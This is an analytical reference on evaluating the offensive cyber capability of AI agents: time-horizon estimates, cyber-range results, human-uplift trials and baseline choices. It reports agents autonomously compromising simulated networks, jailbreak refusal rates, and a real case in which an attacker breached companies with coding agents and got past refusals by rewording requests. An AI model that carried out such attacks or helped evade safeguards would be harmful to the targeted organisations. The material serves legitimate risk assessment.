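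Success rates are hard to compare across suites because they depend on how difficult the tasks are. AISI therefore also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI sets that rate at 80% and uses what it calls its narrow suite, a set of self-contained tasks that each require the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system.

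AISI first gives every task a length. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and works out how the success rate changes with length. A common way to do this, which the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks, is to fit a curve of the form

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

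where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and k is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the left side to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/k). If k is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if k is 2, it is half. One of AISI's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it estimates would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

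The estimate holds for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. AISI keeps both fixed so that it can compare models over time, and says that these limits lead it to understate what recent models can do. The horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of progress but a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

The measured progress was fast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement is reassuring because METR uses different tasks, although the two organisations tested many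 of the same developers' models.

By May 2026 the suite no longer gave useful time horizons for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with the cap in place.

On the curve with k at 2, a model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours would succeed at a 12-hour task about 99% of the time, and a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours would almost never fail. Evaluators cannot tell these models apart from their results on a handful of long tasks. They also cannot estimate how quickly reliability would fall on longer tasks, so k is uncertain too. AISI concluded that both models had clearly beaten its earlier trend, but it could not say whether a faster trend had begun.

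The longest tasks were a weak basis for estimates even before the suite saturated. AISI had few human timings for the six longest, and another expert might have been much faster or slower. Six other long tasks might also have suited the models less well. These uncertainties don't change the direction of the trend, but I would not put much weight on any specific time-horizon estimate for a model that solves nearly every task.

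Newer suites use harder targets. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, runs one called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the Medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on the Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model.

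Irregular also ran both models on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a whole attack, adapt it and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. In Anthropic's test on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68% of its attempts. The two sets of results can be used to rank the models only if the testers used comparable scaffolds and budgets.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

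AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than a typical Opus 4.6 run. Much of the gap between the models therefore comes from those three runs. They also matter most for the argument about execution uplift, because an operator who cannot finish the attack himself gains little from an agent that stops at step 18.

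Small gains in reliability at each step have a large effect over a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one chance at each, it would need to succeed at about 96% of them to finish 30% of its runs, and at about 98% to finish 60%. AISI saw a change of this size within one model's development when it later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development), which finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

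Ten runs are too few to measure such differences well. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much in almost one comparison in five. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no earlier model had passed it. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer checkpoint did in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version's failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching them.

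AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. Both ranges lacked active defenders, and the tests did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off an alert. Mythos Preview would probably have scored higher with more computation, since it was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens.

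### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted a weak path in the network for the agent to find, so a model could in principle do well by recognising the kind of weakness that designers like to plant. AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, without a planted path. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route that nobody had deliberately left open, through a network whose security had been reviewed by specialists.

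AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, reviewed the design. It found no complete route to the objective, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

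The simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The agent started on its own machine with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research area and gave it no further guidance.

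AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models had a 100% completion rate, so time and cost distinguish them better. The narrow suite's token cap would be misleading here, because the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 29 times that many tokens.

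Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not show that the model never fails, because a model with a true completion rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. But the difference between its result and GPT-5.6 Sol's is too large to be luck, unless AISI gave the older model very few attempts.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of this length could not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run some in parallel. An attacker with access to the model could do the same. For an experienced intruder, who might have reached the objective without the agent, running attacks in parallel may be the main form of execution uplift.

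AISI reported that the models worked much as a researcher would, forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing tools when existing ones did not work. It had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. If the description is accurate, the result is harder to explain as recall of a known solution, which is a common worry about public capture-the-flag tasks.

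#### The misconfiguration

A misconfigured router in the range gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". According to Diario TI, AISI missed the error in its own review.

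The result therefore provides no good evidence that either model could have broken in from outside, but it is still evidence of what the models can do once they can reach the internal systems. The error is also unlikely to explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and never succeeded. Real networks contain unnoticed mistakes, so an agent's success after one is not unrealistic, but this is a different test from the one AISI meant to run. For the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

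#### The other conditions

Zero Energy ran its tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so it measures c in the earlier formula but not s. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which test attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither rate can simply be used as s. An attacker who can rephrase a request many times may succeed more often than the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse would suggest, but a long attack also gives the safeguards many chances to stop him.

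This gap may not protect anyone for long. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by four to six months. He expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Users who run a model on their own hardware can often remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor what they do.

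The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. An agent could work for 15 hours without anyone disconnecting the machine it was using. The lack of a security team is probably the largest difference between the range and a well-run company. Zero Energy offers no evidence about whether the models could avoid or outpace such a team.

Several narrower conditions also made the network easier to attack or less typical. AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for at least some of their security. It also had no old, neglected systems, which probably made it harder to attack than many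 real networks. Each run ended once the agent had obtained what it needed for administrative control, so the agent did not have to use that control.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' performance on this test, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results. However, the models could succeed less often against real companies, because the router error and the missing defenders made this network easier to attack.

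In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh similarly warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

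AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical cyber threshold. The results fit one part of the threshold's definition well, since the agents devised and carried out an attack from a high-level goal with no human help. How well they fit the rest depends on whether a network with some protections switched off and nobody watching it counts as a hardened target.

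### Phishing and computational biology

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can deceive people without human help. A spear-phishing message is a fraudulent message written for one recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a system that gathered public information about each target, then wrote and sent a personal email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. The share who clicked on a link was 12% for generic messages, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from the automated system, and 56% when a person corrected the system's work. The experiment included people alone, AI alone and the two together, which a cyber range does not, and the results suggest that the human added almost nothing. But with about 25 people in each group, the true rates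 could differ by 20 percentage points or more. The models are also from 2024, and a click is at most an early stage of an attack.

In biology, agent tests mostly cover work that can be done entirely on a computer, such as analysing data. BixBench, which Mitchener and colleagues published in 2025, gives an agent real datasets and a programming environment, and asks it nearly 300 questions that require several steps of analysis. In the original test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only about 17% correctly when they had to write their own answers. Both are now far behind the best models, so that figure is useful mainly as a baseline. Even a perfect score would cover only the computational stages of a project. For the laboratory stages, the best test of uplift would give novices an agent and measure whether they can complete the laboratory work.

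## Whether testing people understates what an agent makes possible

The RAND Corporation has made the most direct comparison of the two approaches, by giving the same cyber challenges first to people and then to an agent. Most of the people failed at the harder challenges even with AI help, while the agent solved all of them. This could mean that trials with people miss most of the danger, or only that AI improved between the two studies.

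### The trial with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, of how much AI helps less skilled attackers. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, who ranged from novices to technical people with some background in security. Half of them could use AI chatbots, which ran on models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

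AI access made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The trial was too small to measure effects of this size precisely. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on a difference between the arms could be as large as 22 points.

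The result on the harder chains is clearer, because almost nobody finished them in the eight hours allowed, with or without the chatbots. If 2 out of 75 people with AI had finished, for example, the true rate for people like them using the same chatbots would very probably be below 10%, so a large uplift would be unlikely. The small sample therefore doesn't explain the negative result on these chains.

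Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished can hide some of the benefit. If a slow novice finishes with AI but would have given up without it, that long time counts against the AI group.

Half the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, unlike the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where the developers' classifiers were off.

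AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks in the chain, and found little of it. Because a person does the work in both cases, that finding has no bearing on what an AI system could do by itself.

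### The retest with an agent

RAND published the second study four weeks after the first. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only to work around hung processes. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20, although one model saved time and money by building on another's work.

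Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that in 2025 were out of reach for novices and even for fairly technical people. They have direct evidence that the agent can solve the challenges, but they ran the agent themselves, so the claim about novices is an inference.

The inference is fairly safe for these challenges because the prompts required no expertise. But the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might have given up too early or waited all day on a hung process. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* that a correct final answer can't show whether the model or the person steering it was responsible. They required entrants in their capture-the-flag competition to submit full conversation logs or records of the agent's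 actions. Similar records from the retest would show how much its "minimal" oversight contributed.

### The two missing conditions

At least three things changed between the studies. The models were newer, an agent had replaced the chatbot, and the human had gone from doing the work to setting a goal and occasionally unblocking the agent. A two-by-two design would separate the first change from the other two:

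| | Person using a chatbot | Agent given the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 models** | RAND's trial: almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not reported |
| **2026 models** | Not reported | RAND's retest: all challenges solved |

RAND's summaries of the two studies report only two of the four cells, and these are at opposite corners. Moving from one to the other changes both the model and the way of using it. If F is the completion rate, the total difference splits into two parts:

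F(new, agent) − F(old, chatbot) = [F(old, agent) − F(old, chatbot)] + [F(new, agent) − F(old, agent)]

The first bracketed term is the gain from handing the work to an agent while keeping the 2025 model, and the second is the gain from then switching to a newer model. Both depend on F(old, agent), the rate at which the 2025 model would have completed the challenges as an agent.

Suppose 2% of people with chatbots in the trial finished a hard chain and the 2026 agent finished it every time, a difference of 98 percentage points. If a 2025 agent would have finished it 90% of the time, 88 of those points come from switching to an agent, and the trial failed to detect a danger that already existed while it was running. If a 2025 agent would have finished it only 10% of the time, 90 of the points come from the newer model, and the trial's result was roughly right for its time but later went out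 of date.

These possibilities have different consequences for policy. In the first case, a developer that relied on a chatbot trial would have released a dangerous model believing it to be safe. In the second, the developer's mistake would be to keep relying on the trial after releasing a better model. The missing test requires only a few agent runs and no participants, but it has to be done while the 2025 models are still available.

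The other missing cell is people using a 2026 model as a chatbot. Filling it would take another human trial, which would show whether advice alone has become good enough. Even a complete table would not separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the human's smaller role. To do that, RAND would have to let novices run the agent and compare their results with the researchers' own.

### Evidence from other tests

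Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran the same models in both roles, though on different challenges from RAND's. They held a 24-hour university competition with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. Forty-one of the 95 competitors took part in the study and could consult three Claude models through an assistant. The researchers also ran those models without human help in four agents, giving them up to three attempts per challenge. The number of challenges solved, out of 17, was:

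| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The strongest combination would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost under $100. This suggests that handing over the work to an agent can make a large difference when the model stays the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Tang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to use the assistant, more than half the competitors were outside the study, and the second-place result is the best of twelve combinations.

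The Opus 4.1 column is the most relevant to RAND's missing cell because participants in RAND's trial could use that model. When run in Claude Code, it solved 8 of the 17 challenges. A 2025 agent might therefore have solved some of RAND's challenges too, but there is no reason to assume it would have solved them all.

The table also shows that the effects of the two changes may not be additive. The weakest combination, Haiku 3.5 in the Cybench agent, solved one challenge. Changing only the model to Sonnet 4.5 added two, and changing only the scaffold to the proprietary agent also added two, but making both changes added eleven. If the same were true of RAND's challenges, most of the gain would have come from combining a better model with an agent, rather than from either one alone.

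Newer models would have made a large difference even if people had been using agents all along. RAND ties the two levels of capability to August 2025 and April 2026. If the length of cyber task an agent can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would have grown a little more than threefold between those dates. On a time-horizon curve with k = 2, such growth would raise an agent's success rate from 20% to about 73% on a task that was originally twice as long as the agent's 50% horizon.

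Agents may also do better partly because they use more computation than a conversation does. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, as agents on two scenarios, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Each doubling of the computation used improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. But RAND's retest cost less than $20 in total, so a huge budget can't explain its result.

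### How a person can lower the result

Adding a person to a capable model can make the result worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found this on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The study compared novices who had several LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions on written questions. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks, and most of them did one task each.

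Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about a 3.5-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with LLMs, above the experts' average. The models came from roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices gained little or nothing, so the type of task seems to matter a great deal.

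Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, novices with LLMs scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 42% and 61%. The models answered in a single pass, while the novices had hours, the internet and several models to compare. Some of the gap may reflect which models the novices chose, since they couldn't know in advance which one would do best on a given test.

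A simple model of the novice's choices explains how this can happen. Suppose the AI gives the right answer with probability a, the person keeps a right answer with probability k, and the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one with probability r. Their joint accuracy is

a × k + (1 − a) × r

If an AI is right 49% of the time, and a novice corrects 5% of its errors and keeps 80% of its right answers, their joint accuracy is about 42%, worse than the AI's alone. The novice would have to keep about 95% of the right answers to match the AI, and more than 99% if the AI were right 90% of the time. So as models improve, there are fewer errors for a novice to correct, and second-guessing puts more right answers at risk.

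Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that people second-guessed the models. About 83% of participants with LLMs tried to verify the models' output, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Checking an answer is usually sensible, but a novice may lack the knowledge to do it well.

People had almost the opposite problem in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, where they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested and typically reported the output back within about 23 seconds. An expert who reviewed some of the logs thought these users had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent runs the commands itself, so it doesn't depend on a person to pass along the error message that explains a failure.

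People with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience. The less experienced users gave poorer context, and some kept asking for the solution. Nearly all the refusals were to people new to AI, often because of how they had worded a request. If the same was true in RAND's trial, some of the refusals there may reflect users' inexperience as much as the strength of the safeguards.

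A skilled person can have the opposite effect. The proprietary agent failed on five of Tang and colleagues' challenges. When its developers retried those five and gave it occasional guidance, it solved two, which moved it from second place to first. In one case the agent had wasted its budget trying to run a program that its environment couldn't display, and a person told it to try another approach. Extra attempts might account for some of this gain.

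The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues also scored 28% on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21% for the best model. The test is a set of very hard questions from many fields. This is weak evidence that the novices contributed anything themselves, because a few participants had found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on the test early.

NeuroGrid, a larger competition, offers some evidence on how people perform when they supervise agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage in challenges solved fell from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%. The smaller advantage among top teams fits RAND's finding of a larger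 gain for novices on the easiest chain. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and people who build agents for a competition may be unusually capable or keen.

### Why attackers' behaviour still matters

People who favour human trials can accept all of this and still object that a real attack begins with a person, who has to choose a target, pick a model, get past its safeguards and decide what to do when something goes wrong. If novices misuse the tools, their mistakes lower the risk, and a test that removes those mistakes will overstate it. Human uplift studies, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define them, measure AI's effect on human performance, so a participant's poor prompting belongs in the result.

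Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They say that a risk assessment has to consider whether attackers will adopt a model and what damage they could then do, as well as what the model can do. A model that solves every challenge adds little risk if few attackers use it for such tasks.

There is some evidence that more dangerous attackers use models differently. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the more lasting difference between attackers is the scaffolding they build around the model. According to Anthropic, the higher-risk attackers build systems that link the stages of an attack and need minimal human input. The study covers only attackers Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful ones.

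That finding supports both sides. It means that a test with plain prompts and a standard agent may understate what a skilled attacker can do, so it is worth studying how such attackers work. But it also means that the attackers of most concern are moving away from carrying out each step themselves, which is the way of working that RAND's trial measured.

A real case from June 2026 suggests that some unskilled attackers are starting to delegate the work to agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions and left the agents to work out the details. The models raised only ten policy violations across all the sessions, and he got round most of them by rewording his requests.

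This single case came to light because the attacker was careless, so it is weak evidence of how often novices succeed. It does show that a person can get a lot from an agent without first learning to instruct it well. His own limits still affected the outcome. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money, and he exposed his identity by asking an agent to edit his CV. A test that ended when the agent obtained the data would have counted his attacks as successes and missed both failures.

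The objection is therefore a good reason to keep testing people, but not to keep testing them only with chatbots. Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of human–AI interaction a standard part of cyber assessments. A trial could randomly assign novices to work without AI, with a chatbot or with an agent, using the same model in both AI groups. The results would reflect the novices' mistakes, and those in the agent group could still hand over the work. If the agent group did far better than the chatbot group, the difference would directly estimate how much a chatbot trial understates what those people could do.

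## What the result is compared with

A human trial includes its own baseline, because people in the control arm do the same task without the model. An agent test usually has no control arm. Its designers might report that the agent completed 30% of its runs, and readers have to choose a baseline to compare that with.

The choice of comparison can affect measured uplift as much as the agent's completion rate does. Suppose a novice hands an attack to a new agent and succeeds 30% of the time. The invented success rates below show how his uplift would change with what he might have used instead.

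| Alternative to the new agent | Question the comparison answers | Success rate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet, without AI | Does the agent add anything to public information? | 2% | 28 points |
| Tools available in 2021 | How much has AI added since then? | 1% | 29 points |
| Existing attack software | Does the agent do more than ordinary automation? | 5% | 25 points |
| The developer's previous model | What has changed with this release? | 25% | 5 points |
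| The best freely downloadable model | What would restricting this model prevent? | 18% | 12 points |
| A hired professional | Is the agent a cheaper or faster substitute? | 60% | −30 points |

### Baselines without AI

Most trials with people use the internet as the baseline. Gupta and colleagues, for example, define uplift as the gain over publicly available research and tools. Vaccaro and colleagues add widely available software to the baseline. This matters most for cyberattacks, where ready-made software already automates some of the work for people with little skill.

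Agents often use such software, as they do in The Last Ones. A tester could run the same tools from a fixed script, with no model, and record how many steps they completed. If the script completed 8 of the 32 steps and the agent completed 16, the model would have added 8 steps. This would work as a low-effort control condition, provided that the script's author knew nothing about the network in advance.

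OpenAI's fixed baseline for biology and chemistry is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The company tracks a danger only if the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. In May 2026, OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline in its Frontier Governance Framework. For AI research, the Preparedness Framework uses a 2024 baseline.

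Under OpenAI's cyber thresholds, a model reaches the High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, but OpenAI doesn't say when the bottlenecks must have existed. If an earlier model has already removed a bottleneck, a literal reader could conclude that the next model removes nothing. The Critical level has no baseline because it describes only what the model can do.

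A fixed year prevents the baseline from drifting, but it becomes harder to test against as time passes, because researchers can't give a control group the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues came fairly close in their laboratory trial by blocking chatbots and AI-written search summaries, but their control arm could still read anything that people had published since. On a strict reading, information that a model passes on from a 2024 textbook counts as uplift over 2021, even though a novice could have bought the book. OpenAI may change the year in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

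### Baselines that move

Developers routinely compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main comparison. Comparing with the previous model is convenient because the developer can run both models with the same tasks, scaffold and budget, so any difference comes from the model. It also shows whether the safeguards chosen for the old model need to be reviewed. But a small difference doesn't prove that the new model is safe, because if the old model was just below a threshold, a small gain can be enough to cross it.

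The best freely downloadable model is a harder baseline to define, because it depends on what other developers release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

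The size of the gap depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the narrow tasks, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, on The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skills or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

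A gap in months can also hide a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Mythos Preview had finished all of its steps two months before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Whether other AI models belong in the baseline

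The argument for including open-weight models is that a developer can prevent only the harm that attackers couldn't do anyway. Suppose a closed model would complete an attack 50% of the time, but an attacker has only a 20% chance of getting past its safeguards, so his overall chance of success is 10%. If a downloadable model without effective safeguards would succeed 20% of the time, the closed model adds nothing to his chances, despite being much more capable. This case is plausible because AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of the two open-weight models, and a few repeated attempts were enough to overcome DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals.

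The main worry about comparing each release only with the last is that every release will seem harmless. If a developer adds safeguards only when a release raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 5 percentage points, six releases that each add 4 points will raise it by 24 points without triggering any safeguards. Competition makes this easier, because each developer can use a competitor's latest model as the baseline.

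An open-weight baseline has the same weakness even if nobody exploits it. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, AISI's figure, and open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, the best closed model would always manage tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could. A tester who looked only at this ratio couldn't tell whether the closed model could handle an hour of expert work or a month of it.

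AISI describes the months between the release of a closed model and its downloadable equivalent as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A developer who dismisses a model's uplift as temporary may deprive defenders of this time. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so an open-weight release raises the baseline permanently.

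OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so releases by other companies don't affect whether a model reaches it. But OpenAI does consider other companies' models when deciding which safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

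Those conditions prevent two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, because they can't each be more protective than the other. Several companies could still settle for being slightly more careful than the least careful developer. The risk condition is also easier to satisfy once a dangerous model is available, since any further increase in risk will seem small.

A fixed baseline seems best for judging how dangerous a model is, and a moving one for judging what a particular restriction would achieve. A developer who publishes only the comparison with the moving baseline leaves out the total rise in risk. That total matters more to defenders because they have to cope with every model that attackers can use.

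### From a completion rate to a lower bound

With an estimate of what an operator could do alone, an agent's completion rate gives a lower bound on uplift. The derivation is this reference's own. Let a be the probability that the operator can meet the test's starting conditions, q the probability that the agent then succeeds, and b the probability that the operator would succeed alone. Then

P(success with the agent) ≥ a × q

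and therefore

uplift ≥ a × q − b.

The first line counts only cases where the operator meets the starting conditions, so any success in other cases would raise the true figure. It also assumes that his interventions do no harm and that the real target is no harder than the test. The earlier estimate of uplift, s × c − b, multiplied the completion rate by the operator's chance of getting the agent running, whereas a here covers everything the test provides, including a foothold.

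Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones gives q = 0.3. For a novice, b is probably close to zero, since almost nobody in RAND's trial finished the harder attack chains, although those were different challenges. The bound then depends almost entirely on a:

| Chance of meeting the starting conditions (a) | Lower bound on uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 300 |
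| 0.5 | 15 points | 150 |
| 0.1 | 3 points | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 points | 3 |

The same test result is therefore compatible with either a very large uplift or a negligible one. Testers put most of their effort into measuring *q*, but for many operators *a* is more important and less certain. Someone who can buy access to a network from another criminal may have a high value of *a* without any technical skill.

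When a is small, even a tiny b matters. If the novice had a 0.5% chance of succeeding alone, the bound in the last row would be −0.2 points. A negative bound means only that this calculation can't establish any uplift, not that the agent would make him less likely to succeed. The calculation also can't establish uplift for a professional who would succeed half the time alone, because 0.3 × a can never exceed 0.5.

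If the attack requires a foothold, the operator also needs one when working alone. If r is the operator's chance of finishing the attack alone from there, then b = a × r and the bound becomes a × (q − r). Someone who rarely gets a foothold will therefore gain few percentage points from an agent that needs one. As a ratio, the gain is q ÷ r, which doesn't depend on a, so a report that gave only the ratio would leave out the main reason such a person usually fails.

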